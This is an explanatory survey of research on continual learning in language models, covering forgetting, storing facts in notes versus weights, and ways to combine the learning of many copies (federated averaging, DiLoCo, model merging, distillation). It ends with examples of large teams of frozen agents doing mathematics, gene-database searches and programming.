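Forward transfer measures whether earlier training helps with a task the model has not yet trained on. Suppose the original model scored 30 on payroll and 40 on tax. After bookkeeping training it scores 36 on payroll, and after payroll training it scores 44 on tax. Its forward transfer is the average gain, (6 + 4) / 2 = 5.

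A frozen model has a backward transfer of exactly zero because it never changes. A score near zero is therefore a good result only if the model also learned the new tasks.

### Eight methods and four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. In three of the four tests, the model learned in stages of about 500 examples, and the researchers retested it after every stage.

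The new-subjects test moved from using software tools to financial questions and then to biology. The researchers found changed facts by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. They taught the model what had changed and also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. In the third test, which had a slow, noisy trend, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on one year at a time from 2015 to 2020. In the last test, an agent worked in a web application where each step depended on its own earlier steps, such as creating an email label, renaming it and then applying it. The researchers tried only a playbook and plain fine-tuning in this test, and the playbook ran on a larger model with 32 billion weights.

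| Method | What it changes | Where it did well | Where it did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The instructions in the prompt | Finance questions (up almost 40%); highest scores on changed facts | Lost nearly all of the finance gain after biology; got worse on unchanged facts |
| ACE | A playbook | Past share prices; three-step web jobs (32.4% to 46.5%) | Future share prices; lost its gains after biology |
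| Plain fine-tuning | All weights | Three-step web jobs (0% to 40.0%) | Share prices (near chance) |
| SDFT | All weights, with the previous stage's model as teacher | All three subjects at or above their starting scores; future share prices (about 62%) | Changed facts |
| SDPO | All weights, using the model's own better and worse answers | Kept its gains in finance and biology | Changed facts, in the main test |
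| GRPO | All weights, by reinforcement learning | Best weight-based method on changed facts | Share prices |
| Cartridges | A small trained memory beside frozen weights | Steady on share prices (55–58%) | Learned little in new subjects |
| In-place test-time training | Some weights, with a reset after each input | Lost little | Learned almost nothing |

No method did well everywhere. SDFT keeps the model close to its previous state, which protects old skills and makes weak trends easier to learn, but also makes it harder to drop an old answer when a fact has changed. GRPO can make sharper changes, but it depends on the score being right. For example, a share price can fall after an excellent report, and reinforcement learning then rewards the wrong answer.

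Some of the detailed results are weaker than they look. In the comparison, SDFT initially appeared to halve the model's score on unchanged facts. When the researchers removed Wikipedia edits that only changed wording or format, and gave partial credit for partly right answers, the damage largely disappeared, but so did most of the learning. After these changes, plain fine-tuning and SDFT neither learned the new facts nor harmed the old ones. GRPO and SDPO scored about 0.22 out of 1 in the last month, and SDPO had scored 0.17 before training. SDFT's 62% on future share prices may also be partly luck, because the test had only 50 reports per year and coin flips would get 31 or more of 50 right about 6% of the time.

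The set-up partly explains the results for notes. GEPA and ACE each carried one prompt or playbook through all three subjects, and any answer in the wrong format scored zero. An agent that kept a separate skill file for each subject, as many do, could have learned biology without losing its finance instructions. Qwen3-8B also ran without its reasoning mode. Leading models got much better at learning from notes during 2026, so the study's conclusion that prompts alone are rarely enough may not hold for them.

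### What happens to a fact after training

O'Neill tracked single facts through a long series of later updates. He invented 247 facts, most of which contradict what a model would predict, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." He wrote facts into the weights of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, and asked it about each one in several ways. Some questions only required the model to repeat the fact, while others required it to use the fact, for example to work out whether a solid Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen (it could not, because it would melt).

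O'Neill graded each answer twice. The lenient grade gives credit for stating the relevant fact, while the strict grade also requires the correct conclusion. A model that answers the container question by reciting the sentence about −10 °C passes only under the lenient grade. The difference between the two scores measures how often the model recites a fact without using it.

Training on the bare sentence left a gap of 27.4 points. Training on varied restatements of the same fact cut this to 5.4, even though none of the restatements gave a conclusion that the model could copy. More training on the bare sentence did not have this effect. The model could repeat the fact almost perfectly after 24 training steps, but when a question made it choose between the new fact and its old expectation, it was right only 21–23% of the time after both 24 and 192 steps.

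Varied restatements probably help because a model that sees only one sentence can reduce its loss by memorising the wording. If the wording keeps changing, the model has to learn what the versions have in common. Model size and the number of weights trained made little difference. The gap was about as large in a model with eight billion weights, and it appeared with both adapters and full fine-tuning.

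The later updates did much more damage. O'Neill taught the model 20 facts one at a time and then retested the earlier ones. The model answered 1% correctly after training on bare sentences and 46% after what he calls study training, which combines paraphrases, questions with answers, worked implications and contrasts with what the model would expect. After 100 facts, accuracy on the earlier ones levelled off at 25–28%. A separate run of 100 facts went somewhat better, and the best combination of methods kept between 38.5% and 43.7%.

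Most of the forgotten facts were still in the weights, but the model could no longer recall them when asked. Training had made the sentence stating each fact more probable, and more than half of that increase, on a logarithmic scale, remained even for facts the model now got wrong on every question. After bare-sentence training, 70% of its wrong answers about forgotten facts contained the most recently trained fact, which looks like an extreme case of priming.

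Even before the model forgot anything, it had trouble combining facts from its weights. It correctly answered questions that needed two new facts 32% of the time when both were in its weights and 91% of the time when both were in its prompt. When O'Neill asked it to state a fact it had learned, it succeeded 34% of the time. A model can't search its weights the way a copy can search its notes for every line about a client.

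General abilities were easier to protect. O'Neill used self-distillation to teach a model 20 facts, one after another. When the latest version of the model was the teacher, the teacher changed with each update, errors built up, and the model lost 31 points on tests of general ability. With the original model as a fixed teacher, it lost no points and still remembered 54% of the facts. He also taught all the facts so far to a fresh copy of the original model after every 20 updates. This restored general ability each time but did not bring back the forgotten facts.

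Given these results, a copy that does accounting would do better to keep short facts in notes than to learn them in its weights. A hundred one-sentence facts take up roughly 2,000 tokens, or 0.2% of a million-token context window, so the copy could read all of them at the start of each job. The case for updating weights is stronger for skills, which O'Neill did not test.

### Letting notes and weights share the work

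A model could keep local details in its context window and use its weights only for general skills. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, by Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, tests this combination. Reinforcement learning slowly changes the weights, while another process uses written feedback to quickly improve the instructions in the prompt. The prompt holds the details of each task, so the weights don't need to store them.

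Their method needed as little as a third of the examples that reinforcement learning alone required, and it reached higher final scores. By one measure, the model's behaviour also moved up to 70% less from the original, so it forgot less. It could still learn new tasks when the subject changed, while training the weights alone stalled. These results fit both July studies and make the choice between notes and weights look less stark than the debate between Patel and his critics suggests.

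### Few examples, noisy rewards and self-assessment

A person can learn from one correction. Models are worse at this, and can partly make up for it by generating many versions of a lesson, as SEAL does, but someone must already have put the lesson into words. A trainee accountant learning which discrepancies are worth a phone call may see only 30 cases in a year and never hear a rule. Training a model on 50 paraphrases of "this one was fine" would not teach it the skill.

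Rewards are also scarce in most jobs. The share-price test shows what can happen when the score is noisy, and ordinary work often provides no score for weeks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) lists ten desirable properties of a learning agent, including the ability to credit an action for results that appear much later. It also points out that an agent's own choices determine what it gets to see, so a copy that never phones the client will never find out that it should have.

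The hardest problem may be how a model can judge its own work. Zweiger and colleagues had ready-made questions for every passage, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't extend to ordinary text that lacks such questions. They suggest that the model could write its own while it can still see the passage. Those questions would test whether the model remembers the passage, but not whether the passage is true or the model understood it correctly. If a copy wrongly concluded that a client's payments were duplicates, its questions and answers would repeat the mistake, which is the danger Byrnes described.

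### From small models to the frontier

Almost all of these results come from models with one to eight billion weights. Outside researchers can't train the leading closed models, and training the largest open ones repeatedly is expensive. Frontier developers may know much more than they publish.

Some findings will probably carry over to larger models. The gap between reciting a fact and using it was almost the same at four and eight billion weights, and it comes from the training text, which a larger model would not change. Reinforcement learning can't reward an answer the model never produces, whatever its size, though larger models will produce more right answers on their own.

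Forgetting is harder to predict. A larger model has more room to store new material separately, but the larger models forgot more in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier. Baseten (2026), a company that hosts AI models and also employs O'Neill, argues that breadth is a handicap. People keep learning for decades partly because each of them specialises, while a frontier model has to learn new things without damaging an enormous range of existing skills. That worry is reasonable, but it rests on an analogy. Developers already put their models through many rounds of training after pre-training, and the models come out better overall. But people supervise those rounds, so the improvement doesn't show that a model could do the same alone.

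### Do the pieces already exist?

Some people think that continual learning has an "overhang", meaning that the necessary techniques already exist but nobody has yet combined them at full scale. A model's weights hold more knowledge than a person could acquire in several lifetimes, and its context window holds hundreds of pages that it can consult word for word. It mainly lacks a way to move information from the context window into the weights. Hope does this in small models, as does Titans, an earlier Google design that updates a memory module as it reads. A large developer could try these designs with far more computing power. If they worked, abilities might jump as they did in late 2024, when developers began training models to reason with reinforcement learning.

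Research since then gives this argument some support. O'Neill showed that varied data makes a new fact usable and that a fixed teacher protects general abilities. SEAL showed that a model can learn to produce the varied data itself, and sparse memory layers cut forgetting sharply. Nobody seems to have combined all of these in one large model.

None of O'Neill's methods kept earlier facts reachable, and fixing that may take a new idea. Combining partial solutions is also difficult. Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation in which one agent has all ten of their properties, and they note that a method can look stable only because it stops learning or keeps adding storage. The sleep system unlocks new weights as it learns, so it would eventually run into a storage limit. Many experiments also let researchers reset the agent or tune its settings over a whole run, but a model learning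 on a real job would get only one attempt.

Training data may be another obstacle. A model learns how to learn by training on examples, but most long texts are books and documents, and few of them record someone who fails, gets feedback and gradually improves over months. A developer could collect such records from its own agents, but this would take time and money, so not everything needed to build a model that learns in use would be ready.

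*Nested Learning* came out in December 2025, and in June 2026 Behrouz and colleagues still described language models as largely static after deployment. This is only weak evidence against an overhang, because six months is a short time and a company that had closed one might not announce it. But it may mean that moving these methods from a model of a billion weights to a commercial one is harder than running the same code on more chips.

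## Can the learning of many copies be combined in one model?

If copies learned on the job by updating their weights, their weights would diverge, and a developer would have to combine the changes into one set of weights for each copy to benefit from the others' experience. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks digital systems share what they learn so well that they might be a better form of intelligence than ours. His argument accurately describes how developers train models today, but it is less clear that it applies to copies that have done different jobs.

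### Sharing by averaging

*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) argues that digital models can share what they learn more easily than people can. The connections in a brain suit only that brain, so people pass on knowledge by getting others to imitate them, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". A digital model runs equally well on any number of machines, so thousands of copies can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights. Every copy has then learned from all the data. Hinton gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

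In an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Geoffrey Hinton estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits, while copies with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits by averaging their weights. Even at one bit per weight, a single exchange would equal ten billion sentences, or about 1,600 years of talking at one sentence every five seconds. The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, which summarizes a June 2025 talk, gives a lower figure, "millions of times more efficient".

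These figures measure how much the copies can send each other, not how much they learn. Many of the numbers in a weight change are noise or repeat what other copies send. A short sentence can also teach a lot to a reader who already knows the subject. For example, an accounting copy that reads "the new version rounds sales tax wrongly" can act on it at once.

Averaging of this kind happens in large training runs. The developer puts a copy of the model on each of many groups of chips, and each copy reads a different batch of text. For its batch, copy r works out a gradient g_r, which lists how the error would change if each weight moved a little. The system averages the gradients of all R copies and applies the same small change everywhere:

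θ_new = θ − η × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_R) / R

Here η sets the step size. If the batches are the same size, the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average error, so the result is the same as if one copy had read all the batches. All the copies are identical again before the next step.

A copy at work in an accounting firm is outside this loop. It doesn't compute gradients, and most of its work comes with no correct answer to compute them from. It would also work for weeks between exchanges, while copies in training exchange gradients at every step. A developer that wants to use the experience of such copies could train one model on records of their work, let the copies train separately and average their weight changes from time to time, or let them become specialists and then combine the specialists.

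### Collecting the experience in one place

Pooling records is the simplest method, because the working copies can stay frozen and there is nothing to merge.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), researchers tried this with up to 96 two-armed robots that all used the same model. They first trained the model on human demonstrations and corrections. After that, the robots learned from their own attempts:

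1. Each robot tries the task. A person marks the attempt as a success or a failure and resets the scene.
2. Successful attempts go into a store that covers the whole fleet.
3. After a failure, the system takes up to three seconds of the attempt from shortly before it ended. It searches the store for similar moments in attempts that succeeded.
4. The model trains on the actions in the stored successes, with extra practice on the moments that the search found.
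5. The robots receive the updated model and carry on.

One task was to put a phone and its accessories in the right places in a box and close the lid, which takes two to three minutes. The success rate on this task rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The average across five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, 16.7 points higher than people achieved when operating the same kind of robot by remote control. The researchers tested each model 120 times on two robots that had not contributed to the training, so the skill transferred to other machines.

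Larger fleets generally did better. Each robot worked for the same length of time, so a larger fleet collected more experience. The success rate for packing phones was 86.7% with 16 robots and 98.3% with 96. But with eight robots, the model ended up worse than it started on two of the tasks. The researchers suggest that eight robots may not have produced enough successes to cover the ways the model failed.

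The choice of what to learn from also mattered a great deal. When 16 robots trained equally on all their pooled successes, without the search, they succeeded only 64.2% of the time, 15 points below the starting model. The search raised success by 22.5 points at that fleet size, and having six times as many robots added another 11.6. Similarly, shared notes made a system worse when the lessons were in a plain list, but better when the same lessons were organised in a tree.

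More frequent updates did not always help either. Robots that received a new model every 500 training steps did best, at 86.7%. With an update every 1,500 steps they reached 80.0%. With one every 100 steps they reached 75.0%, possibly because too little experience built up under each version. The 96-robot run fit about 660 robot-hours into one working day, from 10:37 to 18:30 with an hour off for lunch. By contrast, a lesson that has to wait for the next commercial language model can take months to reach every copy.

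The robots had two advantages that most copies doing office work lack. All the robots in a run practised the same task, so the study doesn't test whether one model could learn five different jobs at once. A person also judged every attempt. Some software can get similar judgments from its users for free. A coding tool, for example, can record whether a programmer keeps or deletes each suggestion, and its developer could train on millions of these signals a day. They are weaker evidence of success than a closed phone box, because a programmer may keep a suggestion that turns out to contain a bug. Feedback is harder to get in bookkeeping, where an error may be found a year later or never.

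Records can also pass between models that have different weights. Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, trained several different models at the same time and compared sharing complete attempts, only scores, or only correct solutions. Sharing only correct solutions, and only with models that had failed at the same problem, gave the best balance between stable training and learning something new.

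Sharing complete attempts works less well because the usual reinforcement learning methods assume that the model being trained also made the attempts. If another model made them, the training has to correct for the difference, and the corrections become erratic when the two models behave very differently. Identical frozen copies avoid this problem at first because training starts from the same weights that made the attempts, but the problem returns as training moves the new model away from those weights.

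### Averaging the weight changes

Sometimes the records can't leave the place where the work happened. Federated learning deals with this by sending the training to the data, for example on people's phones. Each device trains its own copy for a while and sends back only the change in its weights. In federated averaging, which dates from 2017, a central server then computes

θ_new = θ + Σ_k (n_k / n) × (θ_k − θ)

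The old shared weights are θ, and the weights of copy k after its own training are θ_k. Copy k trained on n_k of the n total examples, and its change to the weights is multiplied by n_k/n, so copies with more data have more influence on the result. Suppose one weight starts at 1.0. A copy at a large firm trains on 300 records and moves it to 1.4, and a copy at a small firm trains on 100 records and moves it to 0.8. The new shared value is 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × (−0.2) = 1.25.

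DiLoCo, introduced in 2023, applies the idea to training large language models in data centres with slow connections between them. Each data centre trains a full copy of the model for H steps between exchanges, which cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of H. The system then averages the copies' changes and moves the model in that direction, adding some momentum from earlier rounds. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, this gives much better models than plain averaging.

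The copies lose something by working apart, and Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues measured how much in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (October 2026). They trained models of 178 million and 512 million weights on a fixed amount of text divided among up to 96 copies, which averaged their changes every 30 steps. The table shows the larger model's final loss (lower is better) for four optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes.

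| Optimiser | Synchronised at every step | 8 copies | 96 copies | Increase at 96 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPlus | 2.610 | 2.610 | 2.663 | 2.1% |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 2.579 | 2.676 | 4.4% |
| Muon | 2.586 | 2.615 | 2.787 | 7.7% |
| AdamW | 2.646 | 2.691 | 2.958 | 12% |

A 2.1% increase in loss means the model gave the correct next token about 5% less probability, on a geometric average. With AdamW, it gave about 27% less. So a developer who chooses the optimiser well can average the work of nearly 100 copies with a modest drop in performance. That drop also shrank as the models and the amount of data grew.

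Most of the damage remained even when the copies averaged after every step, which gave them little chance to drift apart. On the smaller model, Belilovsky and colleagues trained 64 copies with SPlus and got a loss of 2.942 when the copies averaged every 30 steps, 2.912 when they averaged every step, and 2.853 with full synchronisation. Averaging every step still differs from full synchronisation because most optimisers rescale each gradient before using it. Each copy has a small, noisy batch, and rescaling 64 noisy gradients and then averaging them gives a different result from averaging them before rescaling.

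Drift does matter over longer periods. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), quality falls as the copies take more steps between exchanges, because their changes then agree less with those synchronised training would have made. A month at an accounting firm could involve far more than 30 steps.

These experiments are hard to apply to copies at work for two reasons. The total amount of text was fixed, so extra copies brought no new experience, whereas 1,000 working copies would bring 1,000 times as much as one. This makes the results look worse than they would be in use. But the copies also all read random samples of the same text, which makes the results look better, because copies in a law firm, a hospital and a school would push the weights in different directions from the start.

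Real copies would also work at different speeds and sometimes drop out. In Google's decoupled version of DiLoCo, a central synchroniser combines weight changes once enough copies have sent theirs, while the other copies keep working. It weights each copy by the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by the number it processed per step, so a copy that processed twice as many tokens in the same number of steps counts four times as much. Google simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. A single synchronised system that could continue without its broken parts used 40% of its capacity for useful work, compared with 86% for a system split into 16 independent groups. Google built this to make pre-training more robust, but a developer could use much of the same system to collect weight changes from copies on the job.

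### Combining copies that have already specialised

DiLoCo combines its copies repeatedly during training, whereas model merging combines models once, after they have finished training on different subjects. *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) explains that merging requires neither joint training nor the original data. The developer subtracts the shared starting weights from each trained model's weights to get a list of changes called a task vector, then adds some combination of the task vectors to the starting weights.

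Suppose a model has only two weights. Learning payroll raises the first weight by 2, a change of (2, 0), and learning tax raises the second by 2, a change of (0, 2). The table shows the result of adding or averaging two copies' changes.

| Changes in the two copies | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | (2, 2): both skills in full | (1, 1): half of each skill |
| (2, 0) and (2, 0) | (4, 0): overshoots | (2, 0): the skill in full |
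| (2, 0) and (−2, 0) | (0, 0): both lost | (0, 0): both lost |

Averaging suits copies that have learned the same thing and adding suits copies that have learned different things, but a group of working copies will have learned some of each. In the accounting example, 400 of the 1,000 copies ran into the fault in the invoicing program. If they all changed their weights in the same way in response, averaging across all 1,000 would keep 40% of that change. It would keep only 0.1% of what a single copy learned about how one client likes its expenses grouped. Adding would keep what that copy learned in full, but would apply the invoicing change 400 times over.

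Real networks don't store one skill per weight, so the copies' changes usually overlap and partly cancel. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a method called TIES that tries to limit this. It drops the smallest changes, finds whether most copies raised or lowered each weight, and combines only the changes that agree with the majority. If two copies raised a weight by 2 and a third lowered it by 2, the plain mean is about 0.67, while TIES ignores the third copy and gets 2. That is sensible if the third copy was mistaken, but if it had correctly learned that its own firm does things differently, the merged model would lose that lesson.

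Merging also depends on the models having started as copies of the same model. The order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. One network might recognise dates with its first unit and amounts with its second, while another has them the other way round. Both work equally well, but averaging them gives two units that each respond half to dates and half to amounts. Copies of one model start with the same arrangement, and short training mostly preserves it. Even recent methods, such as the one in *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging* (2026), cover only specialist models that a developer has fine-tuned from the same base model.

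This matters every time a developer releases a new base model, because the changes that copies made to the old model will not fit the new one. It may be possible to translate those changes for the new model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) reports evidence from November 2026 that language models represent information so similarly that a simple rotation and scaling can translate between them. But this doesn't show that a year of bookkeeping experience could be carried over in the same way.

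Even copies with a common ancestor become harder to merge as they learn more, so letting each copy keep learning its job conflicts with pooling what the copies have learned. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that training specialists until they stopped improving gave no better merged model than training them for one pass through their data. This is because a short period of training changes the weights in almost the same way as one step of joint training would. After that, each copy updates from weights that the others never reached, so its changes fit the shared starting point less well.

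### What merged models lose

The most relevant tests combine AI agents with different skills. *ACLArena* (2026) merged several versions of an agent in different proportions. Equal proportions gave the best average score, 31.6. Giving more weight to the version trained to search raised the search score to 44.5 but lowered the average to 29.5, and favoring other versions had a similar effect. Different proportions weakened different skills, and no fixed mixture did well at all of them.

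It can be hard to tell that a merge has gone wrong. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) combined pairs of skills in models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They measured interference as the gap between the merged model's next-word probabilities and those expected if the effects of the two changes simply added up, as a share of the total change in the model's behaviour. In a model of 1.5 billion weights, code interfered more with safety training than with maths. The difference was about 6 percentage points on prompts about code, 7.6 on general instructions and practically nothing on maths problems.

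The format of the prompts mattered just as much. On one set of code prompts, the difference was 6.9 points. It fell to 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the template they had used in training, and rose to 12.5 in a chat format that the skills had not been trained on. Tests that ran the generated code didn't reliably detect the difference. Developers usually test models with neatly formatted prompts, so they could approve a merged model whose skills still interfere when users write in their own way. The study measured changes in probabilities, which don't necessarily make answers worse, but its results are a reason to be careful with merged models that have done well on benchmarks.

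Distances between weights are no better as a warning of interference. *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging* roughly measures interference by the average squared distance between the merged change and each original change, relative to the original's squared size. In the two-weight model, the sum (2, 2) keeps both skills but scores 1, the same as when (2, 0) and (−2, 0) cancel completely. The mean (1, 1) weakens both skills but gets a lower, supposedly better, score of 0.5.

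Some methods partly address the difficulties of merging specialists. Normally a developer has to build and test each candidate merge, which takes a lot of computation when there are many specialists. *Watch Where You Linearize* proposes choosing the mixing proportions beforehand by predicting how well each mixture would match the specialists' own answers on a few unlabelled examples. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) adjusts the specialists before merging so that each one's changes have less effect outside its own subject, which consistently improved the results for both language and images. But 1,000 specialists would form 499,500 pairs, and a method that makes one pair compatible may not make all of them compatible at once.

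### Teaching one model from many specialists

Distillation avoids the problem of combining weights because it transfers behaviour instead. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton et al., 2015) argued that people too easily identify a model's knowledge with the values of its weights. A small model could learn to behave like a group of models by imitating their average output, and it typically did much better than a small model trained directly on the original data. The imitator sees the probability that the group gives to each possible answer, which tells it much more per example than the correct answer alone. For instance, it learns which wrong answers were nearly right.

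To pool the learning of many working copies this way, a developer would keep one central model with weights φ. Each specialist k would answer questions from its own field D_k, and the central model would train to make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ_k E[KL(p_k ‖ p_φ)], where the average E for each specialist is over questions from D_k

Each specialist teaches the central model only its own subject, so a payroll specialist's changes can't cancel a tax specialist's. The specialists also don't need to have started from the same model. If two of them answer the same question differently because their firms have different rules, the question must name the firm, or the central model will learn a blend of the two answers.

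Patel reported in December 2025 that the AI researcher Beren Millidge had suggested a future in which agents learn on the job and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind" model, which absorbs it in batches by distillation. The agents could be quite specialised, each with what Andrej Karpathy called a cognitive core plus the knowledge needed for its job.

Patel offers this as an interesting possibility and cites no experiment. The central model could still forget old material with each new batch, though it would learn in a separate training phase that the developer controls. The developer would also have to run every specialist on many questions. If the developer has the records the specialists learned from, it may be simpler to train the central model on them directly. Distillation makes more sense when the records can't be moved, or when a specialist has learned something that its records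 don't teach directly.

### The cost of running separate weights

If none of this works well and each customer keeps a copy with its own weights, running these copies would be expensive for reasons unrelated to learning.

A chip can't keep all of a large model's weights in the part where it does its calculations. It has to read them from memory as it goes, and this takes about as long for one user as for many. Developers therefore process a large number of sequences together, where a sequence is one piece of text that the model is writing. A simplified formula for the cost per token is

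cost per token = F / B + v

F is the cost of one pass through the weights, B is the number of sequences that share the pass, and v is the extra cost of each token. Patel estimates that the best value of B for a model like DeepSeek V3, a large open model from China, is more than 2,400. He thinks a single user with their own weights might get 100 times less, or worse, from the same computing power.

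Suppose F is 100 times v. Each token then costs 1.04v with 2,400 sequences and 101v with one, about 97 times as much. If the 1,000 accounting copies shared one set of weights and all worked at once, each token would cost 1.1v. If every firm had its own set of weights and one copy at work, each token would cost 101v, about 92 times as much. A firm with its own weights and 50 agents busy at once would pay 3v per token, which it might well accept for a model that knew its business. Patel concludes that personal weights favour large organisations, whose staff and agents can fill a batch by themselves. A small firm could save up jobs and run them together overnight, but this wouldn't help with urgent work, such as answering a client on the phone.

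Adapters may avoid this problem, because the chips can read the shared weights once for all customers and then apply a different small correction for each. Patel says his argument applies only if a company's knowledge needs changes to all the weights and can't fit into an adapter. Nobody knows yet how much of what a model must learn for a job can fit into an adapter.

Adapters also make pooling harder in one respect. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, the usual merging methods work less well on them because each adapter changes the weights along only a few directions, and these directions differ between adapters. Specialists that take less compute to train may therefore be harder to merge.

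A single shared model takes the least computing power to run, so developers have a strong reason to put general lessons into the shared weights. Local details would then go into adapters or notes. If millions of copies each learn a different job, as some claim they will, and adapters are not enough, each copy would need its own weights. Running them would take far more computing power than running the same number of copies of one model.

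### Experience that customers keep to themselves

Pooling also depends on access to the copies' experience, and many businesses can't or won't let a developer train on their records, partly for confidentiality and partly because their competitors would then use the resulting model. These records will often be the most useful ones, since the public internet already contains plenty of general advice on law and bookkeeping.

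Federated learning is a partial answer, because the files stay where they are. Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024), in *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, point out that commercial products have used it to comply with privacy rules. It fits less well with the leading closed models, because a firm would need the weights to train a copy on its own machines, and the developer wants to keep them secret. The developer could instead do the training on sealed machines, but the firm would have to trust its promise not to look into them. A weight change computed from a client's file might also reveal something about the file.

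Averaging gives firms' secrets some protection, since each of 1,000 equal contributors accounts for only 0.1% of the combined change. But it also mostly erases useful habits peculiar to one firm, leaving what many firms have in common. That may be reasonable for a shared model, though each firm would then need its own notes or adapter for the rest.

Soltoggio and colleagues also point out that, even if everyone agreed to share, each of thousands or millions of learning agents would have to determine which of the others' lessons are relevant to it. Most federated systems avoid this problem by updating one central model for everyone, usually for a single task. Soltoggio and colleagues instead describe a network in which each agent asks others for specific knowledge when it needs it. This could suit copies in different trades, but each copy would again end up with its own weights, which has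 the drawback described above.

Patel expects developers to pressure customers who won't let models train on their sessions. If models come to improve mainly through use, he thinks developers may charge less to companies that allow this training, especially on difficult and valuable work, and may keep the best models from those that refuse. A shared model would then learn most from companies that value the discount or the better model more than secrecy. An accountant who has promised clients confidentiality could not agree, whatever the terms.

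## What teams of frozen copies have achieved

Developers already run hundreds or thousands of copies of a model on one project without changing the model's weights. These projects are the best available evidence of how much copies can do together without lasting learning. The results depend heavily on the kind of work.

### How a team works

Most teams have a lead agent that divides up the assignment and starts other copies to work on the parts. Each worker has its own context window, which holds a description of its role and whatever it has read so far. The workers save files in a shared folder and message one another, and the lead combines the results. These files and messages serve as the team's memory for the length of the project. A copy that has run out of room in its context window can reread them, and a copy that joins late can use them to catch up.

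*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes one such team. Its lead, called the CEO, writes a plan, hires up to eight specialists, such as a data engineer, and chooses each one's tools. The agents communicate on a message board with a channel for each topic. An agent can receive every post in a channel, a short preview, or nothing unless a colleague mentions it by name. Longer documents go into an archive, and any agent can read the full record of what a colleague has done. Each agent has a context window of 131,072 tokens, and the harness summarises the older text once the window is seven-eighths full.

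All nine agents run on the same weights, so the data engineer differs from the CEO only in what its context window contains. After the project ends, the team's findings remain only in its files.

### Proving, searching and programming

According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI had about 10,000 agents running at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematics suits such teams well because a copy can check another's intermediate result and build on it without knowing anything about a particular workplace. We can't infer from the team's size how far one strong agent would have got alone.

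Anthropic used about 950 agents to search DNA databases, and they found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system's DNA contains repeats that resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that researchers have used to build gene-editing tools. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Claude made the find "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The agents searched for 21 hours, according to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). If all of them ran throughout, that is about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person. The company did not know what the system does, according to *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026), so its usefulness is unclear.

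The discovery may not have been new either. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told reporters that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that his team had been studying the enzymes for four years. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to a New York Times story carried by The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

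If he is right, the agents searched quickly and widely, but people supplied much of the judgment about where to look. Either way, lasting learning would probably not have helped the agents much, because each could take a different part of the data and recognise an odd repeat there without any experience of the other parts.

Writing software depends much more on what other workers have done. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long and could build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000.

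This team had no lead. Each copy claimed a task by writing a small file in a shared folder, so that others would choose something else, and then merged its finished code into the common version. Every session began with an empty context window, so Carlini told the copies to keep their instructions and progress notes up to date. The copies coordinated thousands of pieces of work this way, but towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before, and Carlini could not get the copies past several remaining faults. Opus 4.6 is now an old model, and the Redwood Research finding on very large, easily checked programming jobs suggests that current models would get further.

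### Longer tasks and faster laboratories

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the agent has an even chance of completing. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

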